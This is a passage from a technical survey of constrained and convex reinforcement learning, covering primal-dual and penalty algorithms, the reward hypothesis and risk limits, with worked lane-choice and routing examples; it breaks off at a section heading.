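Ying and colleagues maximise a concave function f(λ) of the occupancy measure λ subject to a convex limit g(λ) ≤ 0, and prove that a fairly simple primal-dual algorithm approaches the best possible result, at least on average. None of the three works they cite for driving, cybersecurity and finance needs a nonlinear objective or limit, so the case for their formulation rests mostly on its mathematics.

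### Why policies are harder to search than occupancy measures

In terms of λ this is a convex problem, and standard software can solve it if λ is small. On a 200 × 200 grid with five actions, λ has 200,000 entries. If the state also includes two velocities with 200 possible values each, it has 8 billion. Ying and colleagues therefore search over the parameters θ of a policy instead:

π(a|s) = exp ψ(θ;s,a) / Σₐ′ exp ψ(θ;s,a′)

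Here ψ gives each action a score and may be a neural network with weights θ. The formula, called a soft-max, turns the scores into probabilities.

The problem is no longer convex in θ. As in maximum-entropy exploration, averaging two policies' action probabilities differs from tossing a coin before each run to choose between them, and the difference also affects whether limits are met. Suppose a robot falls off a ledge only if it turns left at two corners in a row. One policy turns left and then right, and another turns right and then left. Neither ever falls, so tossing a coin between them is also safe. But a policy that averages their action probabilities turns left with probability one half at each corner, so it falls on a quarter of its runs.

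The soft-max also distorts the objective. On the two-lane road from the introduction, let θ be the left lane's score minus the right lane's, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The imitation objective −2(p − 0.7)² still has its only peak at p = 0.7, but it is not concave in θ because it flattens out far from the peak. Its slope is 0.2 at θ = 0 and only 0.018 at θ = −5, so a car that starts with a strong preference for the right lane learns slowly.

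### Hidden convexity

A problem with hidden convexity is non-convex in its parameters but becomes convex after a change of variables, here from θ to λ. Ying and colleagues use this property to prove that their algorithm cannot get stuck at a policy that is better than nearby policies but not the best overall.

Let λ be the current occupancy measure, λ\* the best one and L the concave function to maximise. If λ moves a fraction ε of the way towards λ\* in a straight line, concavity gives

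L((1 − ε)λ + ελ\*) ≥ (1 − ε) L(λ) + ε L(λ\*)

Moving a fraction ε of the way therefore closes at least that fraction of the gap in score. The algorithm can only change θ, so the proof assumes that some θ′ produces the new occupancy measure and that its distance from θ is at most proportional to ε. A gradient step of the right size raises the score by at least as much as moving to θ′ would, minus a constant times the squared distance between θ and θ′. The gain is then at least ε times the gap, and the loss is at most a constant times ε². With a gap of 0.5, a constant of 10 and ε = 0.01, the gain is at least 0.005 and the loss at most 0.001. For any gap above zero, a small enough ε gives a net gain.

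### Slater's condition and strong duality

To handle the limit, the algorithm uses the Lagrangian

L(λ,μ) = f(λ) − μ g(λ)

where the multiplier μ ≥ 0 is the price of breaking the limit. Strong duality means that, at the right price, the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies equals the best score that any permitted policy can achieve. On the two-lane road, with the left lane limited to half the time, the right price is 0.8. The function −2(p − 0.7)² − 0.8(p − 0.5) peaks at p = 0.5, and its value there is −0.08, the same as the best permitted score.

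Strong duality can fail in non-convex problems. It holds here because the soft-max policies can get arbitrarily close to every point in the set Λ of possible occupancy measures, so the problem in θ has the same optimal value as the convex problem in λ. Slater's condition guarantees strong duality for the convex problem. It requires some policy to satisfy the limit by a margin ξ > 0, so that g(λ) ≤ −ξ.

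The condition also implies that the best μ is at most the difference in score between the best permitted policy and the policy with room to spare, divided by that room, ξ. The best permitted policy scores −0.08. A car that always drives on the right scores −0.98 and has 0.5 to spare, so μ is at most (−0.08 + 0.98)/0.5 = 1.8. The algorithm needs such a bound to set a large enough range for μ.

Slater's condition is easy to satisfy when the constraint limits the distance from a known safe policy, because that policy is at distance zero. It fails for a rule that the agent must never enter certain states. Such a rule sets the limit at zero, and the cost of entering those states is never negative, so no policy can be strictly below the limit. New York's ban on levies without a warrant and the quadrotor's height limits are both such rules. An engineer would have to enforce them by restricting the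 available actions, or use a different theorem.

### A temporary reward

With an ordinary reward r, the cumulative reward is V(r) = ⟨r,λ⟩/(1 − γ), and established policy-gradient methods can estimate how it changes with θ. For a general f and g, the chain rule gives

∇θ L = (∂λ/∂θ)ᵀ ∇λ L(λ,μ) = (1 − γ) ∇θ V(r), with r = ∇λ L(λ,μ)

The factor ∂λ/∂θ describes how the shares of time respond to the parameters and does not depend on the objective. The only new term is ∇λ L, which lists how much the Lagrangian would change if each share of time rose slightly. If the algorithm holds this list fixed and treats it as a reward, an ordinary policy-gradient method finds the right direction to change θ. Each step changes λ, so the algorithm must then compute a new reward.

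Suppose the imitating car uses the left lane 90% of the time and the multiplier μ is still zero. Its temporary reward is −2(0.9 − 0.7) = −0.4 in the left lane and −2(0.1 − 0.3) = +0.4 in the right, so it starts using the right lane more. At the best permitted policy, with p = 0.5 and μ = 0.8, the reward is −0.4 in both lanes, so switching lanes more or less often would not increase it. In a classical constrained MDP, the temporary reward is r − μc, up to scale, and changes only when μ does.

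Lee and colleagues' state marginal matching also holds the reward fixed while updating the policy and then changes the reward, but it trains a policy fully on each version of the reward and then averages the policies. The method here takes only one small policy step before updating the reward.

### The primal-dual algorithm

Each round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and adds up the discounted visits to each state-action pair. This gives an estimate of λ.
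2. From this estimate and the current μ, it computes the temporary reward and the value of g.
3. It estimates the gradient from the same episodes with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. It then moves θ a small distance in that direction.
4. It adds a small multiple of g to μ, much as CEM does, and keeps μ between zero and the upper bound.

Suppose the imitating car starts at p = 0.5 with μ = 0, and the algorithm updates p directly, with step sizes of 0.2 for p and 1 for μ. The car's policy first moves towards the expert's, reaching p = 0.69 after two rounds. Then μ rises and pushes p back down. After ten rounds, p is 0.50 and μ is 0.81, almost exactly the solution.

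### Error rates and the safety margin

Ying and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, two errors measured over T rounds shrink at least as fast as T^(−1/3), up to a constant factor. The first is how far the policies' average score falls short of the best permitted score. The second is the average of g over all the policies, or zero if that average is negative.

The exponent comes from balancing the terms in the bound, which are, up to constants, 1/(εT), ε, η/ε and 1/(ηT). Here η is the step size for μ, and ε is the fraction from the hidden-convexity argument. With ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3), every term is at most T^(−1/3). If f is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, the term ε disappears. The best choice is then η = T^(−1/2), and both errors shrink as T^(−1/2).

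Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 1 million rounds at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. The faster rate applies to imitation measured by squared distance, but not to a plain cumulative reward, which has no curvature.

The constants in these rates can be very large. One is the square of the number that limits how far θ must move to produce a given change in λ. For a policy stored as a table of probabilities, Ying and colleagues bound this number by √(2(1 + |A|))/d₀, where |A| is the number of actions and d₀ is the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. With 40,000 states, d₀ is at most 1/40,000, so with five actions the square of this bound is at least 19 billion. The rates therefore describe how quickly the error shrinks as training continues, but do not show how long training will take.

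Ying and colleagues also show how to reduce the average violation to exactly zero. They run the algorithm with a stricter limit, g(λ) + δ ≤ 0, where the margin δ shrinks at the same rate as the error. If the margin is at least as large as the remaining error, the average policy meets the original limit. A margin of 0.01 on the two-lane road would hold the car to 49% in the left lane and lower its best score from −0.080 to −0.088. The method needs enough rounds for δ to become smaller than the room to spare in Slater's condition.

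### Navigation on a grid

The paper's only experiment is a simulated navigation task, not a problem from any of the three fields named in its introduction. An agent has to get from a starting point to a target in a square that the researchers divide into a 200 × 200 grid. It can move in four directions or stay where it is. It receives rewards for approaching the target and a penalty for entering an unsafe region in the middle. There are two good routes. The researchers provide a demonstration route and require the agent's occupancy measure to stay within a Euclidean distance of 0.2 from the demonstrator's.

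The policy is a neural network with two layers of 64 neurons, and each update uses 10 episodes of 25 steps. The trained agent takes the good route closer to the demonstration, as intended. Ying and colleagues do not compare the algorithm with any other method.

This constrained MDP is convex rather than linear because the distance limit is nonlinear, but the danger enters through the reward as a fixed penalty. The limit keeps the agent safe only to the extent that the demonstration is safe. Its strictness depends on the discount factor. Suppose the demonstration and another route are both deterministic, never revisit a cell and have no cells in common. If γ = 0.9, they are 0.32 apart and a cap of 0.2 would exclude the other route. If γ = 0.99, they are 0.10 apart and the same cap would allow it. The distance also ignores how close cells are to each other, so a route one cell to the side of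 the demonstration counts as just as far away as a route on the other side of the square.

### Versions that learn from samples

Bai and colleagues had already studied this kind of problem in 2021. Their algorithm works directly on the occupancy measure and needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² for an error of ε, or about 10,000 for an error of 0.01. It has to store λ, so it does not suit large problems. The multi-agent version that Ying and others published in 2023 scales to large networks of agents, but its guarantee is weaker. It may stop at a stationary point, where no small change improves the policy but a better one may exist.

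The proofs for the original algorithm assume exact gradients, but a real agent has to estimate them. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Concave CMDP with Variance Reduction* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) presents an algorithm that works with estimated gradients and needs only one episode per update. It combines each new estimate of λ with the previous one. Since the previous estimate describes a slightly different policy, the algorithm corrects it with the kind of reweighting that the New York tax team used to test policies on old records. The errors now shrink as T^(−1/4), so reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 100 million time steps of experience, ignoring constants and logarithms.

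They tested the new version on grids of 8 × 8 and 20 × 20 cells, again with a limit on the distance from a reference route. It learned faster than a version that used each episode only once. Averaging 100 episodes per update took 100 times as much data and improved the results only marginally. On the larger grid, they tried 60 combinations of settings and reported the average of the best 12, which makes the method look more reliable than a first-time user would find it.

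### Violations that cancel out

All these guarantees for the primal-dual method apply to averages over the whole of training. Wolf and colleagues object that one policy's slack can then offset another's violation, and that the guarantees do not identify which policy to deploy.

The two-lane road shows how this can happen. Suppose the car earns 1 for each step in the left lane instead of imitating anyone, with the same limit of 50%. Starting from p = 0.5 and μ = 0, with the same step sizes, the car always drives in the left lane after three rounds. The multiplier μ keeps rising, and after ten rounds the car never drives in the left lane. Then μ falls, and after sixteen rounds the car is back near 50% and the cycle begins again. Over these sixteen rounds the car uses the left lane 46% of the time on average, which meets the limit, but eight of the sixteen policies break it. Smaller step sizes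 slow the swings but don't remove them.

A random mixture of all the policies, as in state marginal matching, makes the averaged guarantee usable. Because g is convex, the mixture exceeds the limit by no more than the policies do on average. But it may require storing a million neural networks, and on any given day the car may be running the policy that always drives on the left. Averaging the networks' weights would save space, but the resulting network could behave very differently from all of them.

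The objection is weaker when f is strongly concave, as the imitating car's smooth approach to its limit suggests. If that car alternated between p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, its average violation would be zero, but its average score would be −0.26 instead of −0.08, which the guarantee on the score rules out in the long run. With any strongly concave objective, both averaged errors can be small only if most of the policies are close to the best one. The swings are therefore most troublesome with plain cumulative rewards, which the driving, cybersecurity and finance systems mostly use.

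### A penalty in place of the multiplier

For a fixed β, the policy gradient penalty method of Wolf and colleagues maximises

f(λ) − β [g(λ)]₊²

where [g(λ)]₊ is the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not. In their work f is the entropy. As in the primal-dual algorithm, a single batch of episodes provides both the estimate of λ and the gradient for a temporary reward.

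The penalty has the same slope as a constraint term whose multiplier is 2β times the current excess. This effective multiplier drops to zero as soon as the policy meets the limit, whereas an ordinary multiplier builds up over past violations and takes time to come down again, which makes the car overshoot.

However, the penalty usually leaves a slight violation, because it has no effect until the policy exceeds the limit. With β = 10, the imitating car settles at 53.3% in the left lane instead of 50%. With β = 100 it settles at 50.4%, and with β = 1,000 at 50.04%. A designer who needs the limit to hold exactly can set a slightly stricter one.

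Wolf and colleagues prove that the last policy's expected score is within ε of the best possible, and that its expected violation, counting slack as zero, is at most ε. Slack in one training run therefore cannot offset a violation in another, but the limit still applies to an average over episodes.

The algorithms require strong duality but not Slater's condition. When the constraints are linear, strong duality holds if some policy satisfies them, even with no slack, so the algorithms can handle some rules that leave no margin.

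This stronger guarantee requires a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε⁶. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.1 takes a million episodes and an error of 0.01 takes a trillion. Most of that growth comes from the theoretical batch size, which grows as 1/ε⁴. Wolf and colleagues consider that batch size too pessimistic, and batches of 8 to 72 episodes worked in their grid world.

### How the two methods compare in practice

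In the grid world, the agent has to explore as evenly as possible while avoiding four holes. The cost is 50 in a hole and −0.001 elsewhere, and the total must not exceed zero, so the agent can be in a hole for about one step in 50,000. In the second comparison, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and explore its movements without going too far to either side. Wolf and colleagues tuned the primal-dual method's settings before comparing it with their own method. The table gives the share of policies from late in training that passed each test.

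| Test | Penalty method | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world: within 0.1 of the limit | 97% | 65% |
| Grid world: within 0.01 of the limit | 92% | 51% |
| Cart and pole: within 0.1 of the limit | 97% | 70% |
| Cart and pole: within 0.01 of the limit | 94% | 53% |
| Cart and pole: pole up for more than 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

Entropy's strong concavity should in theory prevent swings, but with noisy estimates and limited training time, the primal-dual policies still swung back and forth across the limit. About half of them met the stricter tolerance, so an engineer could save the policies from late in training, test each one and deploy one that passes. The main advantage of the penalty method is that it reduces the need for this testing, though a few of its late policies also fail.

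β was fairly easy to choose. Raising it from 0.005 to 100 in the grid world hardly changed the final entropy, but lengthened training from about 2,200 rounds to 10,000. When the researchers reduced the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger β. The right value therefore depends on the units of the cost, as with the crash penalties in hand-written driving rewards, but here setting it too high mostly just slows training.

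Two further tests used nonlinear limits, so both the objective and the limit went beyond a classical constrained MDP. In one, the agent explored the grid while staying within a set distance of a reference route. In the other, a simulated point mass explored while staying close to a policy that always heads for the centre. In both, a looser limit led to wider exploration. Wolf and colleagues did not run the primal-dual method on these tasks in their main comparison.

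### General objectives in large or unknown environments

Other recent work drops the hard limit and focuses on learning a general concave objective efficiently. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Moreno et al., 2025) covers an agent that must explore an unknown environment while it learns, but only with small sets of states and actions. Barakat and colleagues (2025) estimate occupancy measures in large spaces by fitting a statistical model to the visited states, and Wolf and colleagues use this estimator for the cart and the point mass.

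In November 2026, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, combined exploration with large state spaces. They assume that the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ M ψ(s′)

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and the agent has to learn only the matrix M. On the 200 × 200 grid with five actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 8 billion entries. With 50 features in each list, M has 2,500. The algorithm estimates M and the occupancy measure, computes a temporary reward, and adds a bonus for actions whose results it has rarely seen.

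If Lin and colleagues' algorithm collects new episodes for every update, it needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε⁴ to reach an error of ε. Reusing old episodes reduces this to 1/ε², but leaves an additional error that depends on the type of policy. For an ε of 0.01, that is 10,000 episodes instead of 100 million, ignoring constants. The guarantee applies to a random mixture of all the policies, so the objection about deploying a single policy applies too. Safety enters only as a penalty in the objective, and Lin and colleagues do not guarantee that the result stays within a limit.

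### Assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy

The hidden-convexity proof requires that the policy can represent every possible behaviour and that, near any θ, different parameters give different occupancy measures. A neural network can hardly satisfy both. On the 200 × 200 grid with five actions, a policy has four free probabilities in each state, or 160,000 in all. If a network has more weights than that, some small changes to them must leave its behaviour the same, because a continuous map to fewer dimensions cannot be one-to-one, even locally. A network with fewer weights generally cannot represent every policy. If the network in the navigation experiment takes the two coordinates as input and returns five scores, it has about 4,700 weights, so the theory does not cover the experiment.

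Even a soft-max with a separate score for each state and action breaks the second requirement, because adding the same amount to all the scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged. That amount can be arbitrarily small, so the soft-max also fails the local version of the assumption used by Ying and colleagues. They recognise that there is no one-to-one match overall, but say that their local version allows for this. Wolf and colleagues repair this case by fixing one action's score at zero in every state and bounding the others. They prove that the assumption then holds for a finite set of states, but they have no such proof for neural networks, and they describe their own tests with continuous states as going beyond the theory.

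Their proof for this repaired soft-max also assumes that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. For a car, this would include states in which it has already crashed. Every policy would then spend some time in those states, so none could satisfy a limit of zero on crashes. A designer could leave the crashed states out of the model, but would then have to ensure by other means that the car never enters them.

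Lin and colleagues' method avoids the one-to-one assumption but requires the features to be known in advance, whereas a neural network normally learns its features during training. Their theory also requires the slope of the objective to change gradually. The slope of entropy becomes infinite as the share of time spent in a state approaches zero, so they add a small constant inside the logarithm, as do Wolf and colleagues. The constant changes the objective most for rarely visited states.

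## Whether a better reward function would be enough

At every step of learning, the algorithms for convex constrained MDPs train the policy on an ordinary reward, which they recompute as the policy changes. This raises an objection to the case against cumulative reward. Perhaps engineers only need to choose the reward better, with a suitable penalty for danger, and can do without concave objectives and explicit limits.

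### The reward hypothesis

The general form of this view is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of what the task is from the question of what signal will get an agent to do it. A designer might think of a task as a list of acceptable policies, or as a ranking from good to bad, and still use a reward to convey it to the agent.

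### A game that keeps changing the reward

Zahavy and colleagues make the best case for rewards in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Their argument starts from a fact about domes. A dome lies below all its tangent lines and touches each of them, so its height at any point is the height of the lowest tangent line there. A tangent line is a linear function of λ, which makes it an ordinary reward plus a constant. Fenchel duality, the general version of this fact, gives

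f(λ) = min over r of { ⟨r,λ⟩ + h(r) }

where h(r) is the constant that goes with the reward r. Maximising f therefore becomes a game. One player chooses r to make the expression in brackets small, and the other chooses a policy to make it large. The second player faces a fixed reward on each turn, so it only has to solve an ordinary MDP.

For the car that should match an expert's 70/30 split between the left and right lanes, the objective is

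−2(p − 0.7)² = min over w of { w(p − 0.7) + w²/8 }

where w is the extra reward for the left lane. The minimum is at w = −4(p − 0.7). Suppose the first player puts the average of all the past values of p into this formula, and the second player replies with the best policy for the resulting reward. If the car begins by always driving on the left, w is −1.2, so the next policy always drives on the right. The average is now 0.5 and w is +0.8, which sends the car back to the left. After ten rounds, seven of the policies drive on the left and three on the right, and a random mixture of the ten has exactly the expert's split.

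Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average approaches the optimum if each player uses a learning rule that does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Several earlier algorithms are instances of the game, including Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning and Hazan and colleagues' maximum-entropy exploration.

So rewards are enough for these tasks if they can keep changing, but the same paper contains a proof that a single fixed reward is not enough for some of them. A designer also has to write down the objective behind the changing rewards before the game can start. In the lane example, the target of 0.7 and the factor of 4 in the rule for w both come from the concave objective. The game does remove the need for a new kind of learning algorithm for the policy.

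### Why the right penalty may not find the right policy

Now suppose the car gets a reward of 1 for each step in the left lane and may spend at most half its time there. A designer could replace the limit with a penalty μ for each step on the left, so that a step in the left lane is worth 1 − μ and a step in the right lane is worth 0. The table compares the result with the 70/30 objective under the same penalty.

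| Penalty μ | Left-lane share, plain reward | Left-lane share, 70/30 objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 47.5% |
| 1 | Any share is optimal | 45% |
| 1.1 | 0% | 42.5% |

With the plain reward, no penalty makes 50% the only best choice. Strong duality guarantees that a correct multiplier exists, here 1, but at that multiplier the policy the designer wants is only one of the best, and others break the limit. Csaba Szepesvári's essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), which uses almost the same example, calls it the scalarization fallacy to think that a designer can add the penalty to the reward and drop the limit. Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays the three moves at random, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

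The 70/30 objective is less sensitive to errors in the multiplier because it is curved. The correct multiplier is 0.8, and an error of 0.1 changes the car's lane split by only 2.5 percentage points. But the curve has to stay in the objective. The temporary reward at the solution is −0.4 in both lanes, so a car trained on that reward alone would earn the same with any split.

Adding a curved term to a plain reward can also make it work. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) warns against fixing even the optimal multiplier, and one of its two methods adds a small bonus for the entropy of the policy's actions. With a bonus weight of 0.1 (using natural logarithms), a penalty of 1 puts the car in the left lane exactly 50% of the time. For a limit of 40%, the designer would set the penalty to about 1.04. But the entropy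 bonus depends on the policy's probabilities, so the objective is no longer a cumulative reward.

### Putting the multiplier into the state

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The agent can solve this task by tossing a coin at every step, which makes it spend a third of its time in each place.

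A weighted reward gives 1 for each step at the base, μ₁ for each step in the first region and μ₂ for each step in the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, leaving too little time for the two regions. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent moves to the region with that weight and never leaves. If both weights equal 1, every policy is optimal.

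Their remedy is to treat the multipliers as part of the state. During training, the program learns the best policy for each of many multiplier values. After deployment, the multipliers keep changing, rising for a region the agent has visited too little and falling for one it has visited more than necessary. They track how far the agent has fallen behind, and the agent switches policy when the deficit gets too large.

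On the two-lane road with the plain reward, suppose μ starts at zero, rises by 0.15 after each step on the left and falls by 0.15 after each step on the right. The car drives on the left as long as μ is below 1, so it stays there for seven steps, until μ is 1.05, and then alternates between the lanes. After 1,007 steps it has spent 507 on the left, or 50.3%. The excess from the first seven steps never disappears, but it becomes a smaller share of the total as the car keeps driving.

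Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, if Slater's condition holds, the agent meets the limits in the long run with probability 1, and its expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the multipliers' step size. In the monitoring task, the agent's time in the first region averaged one third, as required, although none of the policies it switched between would have met the requirements alone. An ordinary primal-dual method had the same average, but after a multiplier passed 1, it needed about 8,000 more batches of ten steps to relearn what to do, whereas the agent with the multipliers in its state switched immediately.

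In a larger simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square. It met all four requirements in each of 100 test runs of 200,000 steps. The agent had no other objective and could spend the other half of its time anywhere, so this test does not measure how much reward the method loses.

A guarantee for every run is stronger than a limit on the average over runs. However, the method relies on making up for past violations, which is possible when the constraint limits time spent in a lane but not when the violation is a crash.

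Other researchers store the accumulated cost in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) contrasts two ways to use it. In earlier work by Sootla and colleagues, the reward becomes minus infinity once a run exceeds its budget, so the aim is for every run to stay within it. The newer method subtracts a bounded amount from the reward when the balance gets worse and adds it back when the balance improves, which allows a run to exceed its budget for a while.

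### What a larger state can fix

These methods replace a reward that changes over time with a fixed reward on a larger state. This raises the question of which limits of reward functions come from missing information in the state, and which would remain no matter how much the state included.

Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step. In one example, an agent on a grid may choose any of four directions but must always move in the same one. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. Adding the previous move to the state solves this, because the reward can then be 1 for repeating that move.

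In another example, an agent chooses between the same two actions in each of two states, and must choose a different action in each. Suppose it visits both states equally often whatever it does. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ those in the second. The two acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁. If both equal the highest possible total, M, then all four rewards add up to 2M. The two unacceptable policies earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂, which also add up to 2M. Neither can earn more than M, so both must earn exactly M. Here too, the designer can fix the problem by recording the earlier choice in the state.

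It is easy to check whether a suitable reward exists for a small problem. Abel and colleagues give a linear program that either finds a reward for a given task or shows that there is none. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and nearly every batch contained some sets that no reward could express. More sets were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others and did not also have to tie with each other. They also used the program to design a reward for a small grid with a fire in one cell, where the acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. A better reward function was enough in this case, because an agent trained on it quickly learned one of those policies, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

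### Limits on averages

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask what conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They consider preferences between probability distributions over whole histories, so the preferences can depend on anything that happens in a run. Their theorem, which has a computer-checked version, states that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory. The fifth requires that adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. This factor serves as the discount.

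The task with two opposite actions violates the fifth axiom, because the better second action depends on the first. A limit on expected cost violates two of the standard axioms. One of them, independence, requires that if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C. Bowling and colleagues show the violation of independence in a small environment with two actions. Three kinds of trip on the two-lane road also show it, if the car earns 1 for each step on the left and the usual limit of 50% applies.

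| Plan | Share of time on the left | Within the limit | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: half on each side | 50% | Yes | 0.5 |
| B: always left | 100% | No | 1 |
| C: always right | 0% | Yes | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 25% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Coin toss between B and C | 50% | Yes | 0.5 |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit, but mixing each with C reverses the order. The other axiom, continuity, requires some weighted coin toss between A and B to be exactly as good as a car that spends 40% of its time on the left. No such coin toss exists, because any chance of B takes the average above the 50% limit, and A alone is strictly better than the 40% car.

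A larger state cannot remove these violations, because the limit applies to the average over runs and the record of one run does not show what happens in the others. Adding the other runs to the state would merge them into one long run with its own limit, which is a different task.

A limit that applies within each run or each day is easier to handle. In the tax-collection example, staff had time to call only some of the debtors in one segment, so the policy chose them at random. If the state recorded the hours already used that day, the office could call debtors until the time ran out, without choosing them at random. But the state would then have to describe the whole office instead of a single debtor.

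*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion without the axioms. It proves that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. Maximising one reward subject to a minimum for another fails this test except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the minimum. The paper's definition keeps the states fixed, but the theorem holds for any set of states, including an enlarged one, as long as the minimum still applies to an expected total.

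They require the reward to rank all policies correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy the best, the designer can do this for any deterministic policy by rewarding exactly the actions it takes. For example, a car that remembers its last lane could earn 1 for each lane change. It would then alternate lanes and spend about half its time on the left. But a car that always stays on the right and one that always stays on the left would both score zero, although only the second breaks the limit. Training rarely finds the best policy, and such a reward does not show which imperfect policies are safe.

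Several rewards, each with a required minimum, can do more than a single reward. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), they can single out any set of deterministic policies. In the task with two opposite actions, it is enough to require the agent to use each action at least half the time.

Whether all this refutes the reward hypothesis depends on whether the reversal in the lane example is reasonable. A defender can argue that it is a mistake, because any harm from driving on the left should carry a penalty that does not jump when the average crosses 50%. This is convincing when someone can value the harm in money, as with a staff hour or a damaged bumper, but less so when a law or contract sets the limit, or when people refuse to trade safety for speed at any exchange rate. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that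 anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to rule out goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

### When a tuned penalty is good enough

An outright ban is the easiest rule to enforce with a penalty. If the car may never use the left lane, any penalty above 1 produces exactly the right policy. In any finite MDP where the agent can avoid the forbidden states completely, a high enough penalty keeps every optimal policy out of them, and raising it further changes nothing. However, a trained soft-max policy still gives every action some probability, so removing the forbidden actions is safer than penalising them.

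Penalties also work when a wide range of penalty sizes leads to the same acceptable policy. For example, the weights on availability all led to running three replicas of a computer service. The designer has to check the resulting behaviour and check it again when the task changes, as was necessary with the crash penalties for driving.

There are acceptable policies that no penalty can produce. Suppose a delivery van can take any of three routes, and its risk must average no more than 5 units per trip.

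| Route | Reward | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Back roads | 0 | 0 |
| Main road | 4 | 5 |
| Motorway | 10 | 10 |

With a penalty μ per unit of risk, the main road beats the back roads only if μ is below 0.8, and beats the motorway only if μ is above 1.2. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so the van never takes the main road. A constrained MDP would not choose it either, because tossing a coin between the other two routes gives a higher reward, 5, for the same average risk. But Szepesvári points out that random decisions are hard to defend where someone has to explain them, as in autonomous driving. A company that ruled out random decisions would want the main road, and would have to search for it among the deterministic policies. That search is hard in large problems, since even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard.

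A penalty that is too high wastes reward. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every policy with the highest reward breaks the limit, every best policy within the limit reaches it exactly. Their algorithm therefore pushes the policy towards the limit from both sides, raising the policy's safety cost when it is too cautious. On a standard simulated navigation task, the algorithm earned more reward and stayed closer to the limit than the methods they compared it with. Staying this close to the limit is sensible only if the limit already includes a safety margin.

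Some comparisons favour penalties over constrained methods. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and penalises the agent when that cost exceeds the limit. On several test problems, this method earned more reward than leading constrained algorithms, kept to the limits better, or did both. However, the agent could observe how close it was to the limit, so the result does not show that a fixed penalty would do as well without that information.

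The penalty method of Wolf and colleagues also did better than a primal-dual method, but its squared penalty adds the curvature that a fixed penalty per step lacks. If the car gets a reward of 1 for each step in the left lane and a penalty of 100 times the squared excess over 50%, it settles at spending 50.5% of its time there. Calculating that penalty requires the policy's overall share of time in the left lane, which can't be determined from a single step.

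## Portfolios and other systems judged on a single run

A limit on an occupancy measure constrains an average over many runs. That suits New York's tax department, which handles thousands of cases at a time, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. It is less suitable for someone saving for retirement, who lives through only one history of the stock market. If their portfolio collapses just before they retire, the gains it would have made in other histories can't make up for the loss.

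### Variance, CVaR and drawdown

Investors often limit risk through the variance, the conditional value at risk or the drawdown. The variance of the total loss over a run is its average squared distance from the mean, so it is high when runs end very differently. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean total loss in a chosen fraction of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) contrasts CVaR with value at risk, the smallest loss in that fraction. Value at risk is the same whether the other losses in the fraction are slightly larger or ruinous.

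Drawdown is the fall from the portfolio's highest value so far. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 − V/M, where V is the current value and M is that highest value. A portfolio that goes from 100 to 120, then to 90, then to 110 has a maximum drawdown of 25%, while one that rises steadily from 100 to 110 has none. Drawdown also depends on the order of gains and losses within a run, whereas variance and CVaR depend only on how total losses are distributed across runs.

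### One toss or ten

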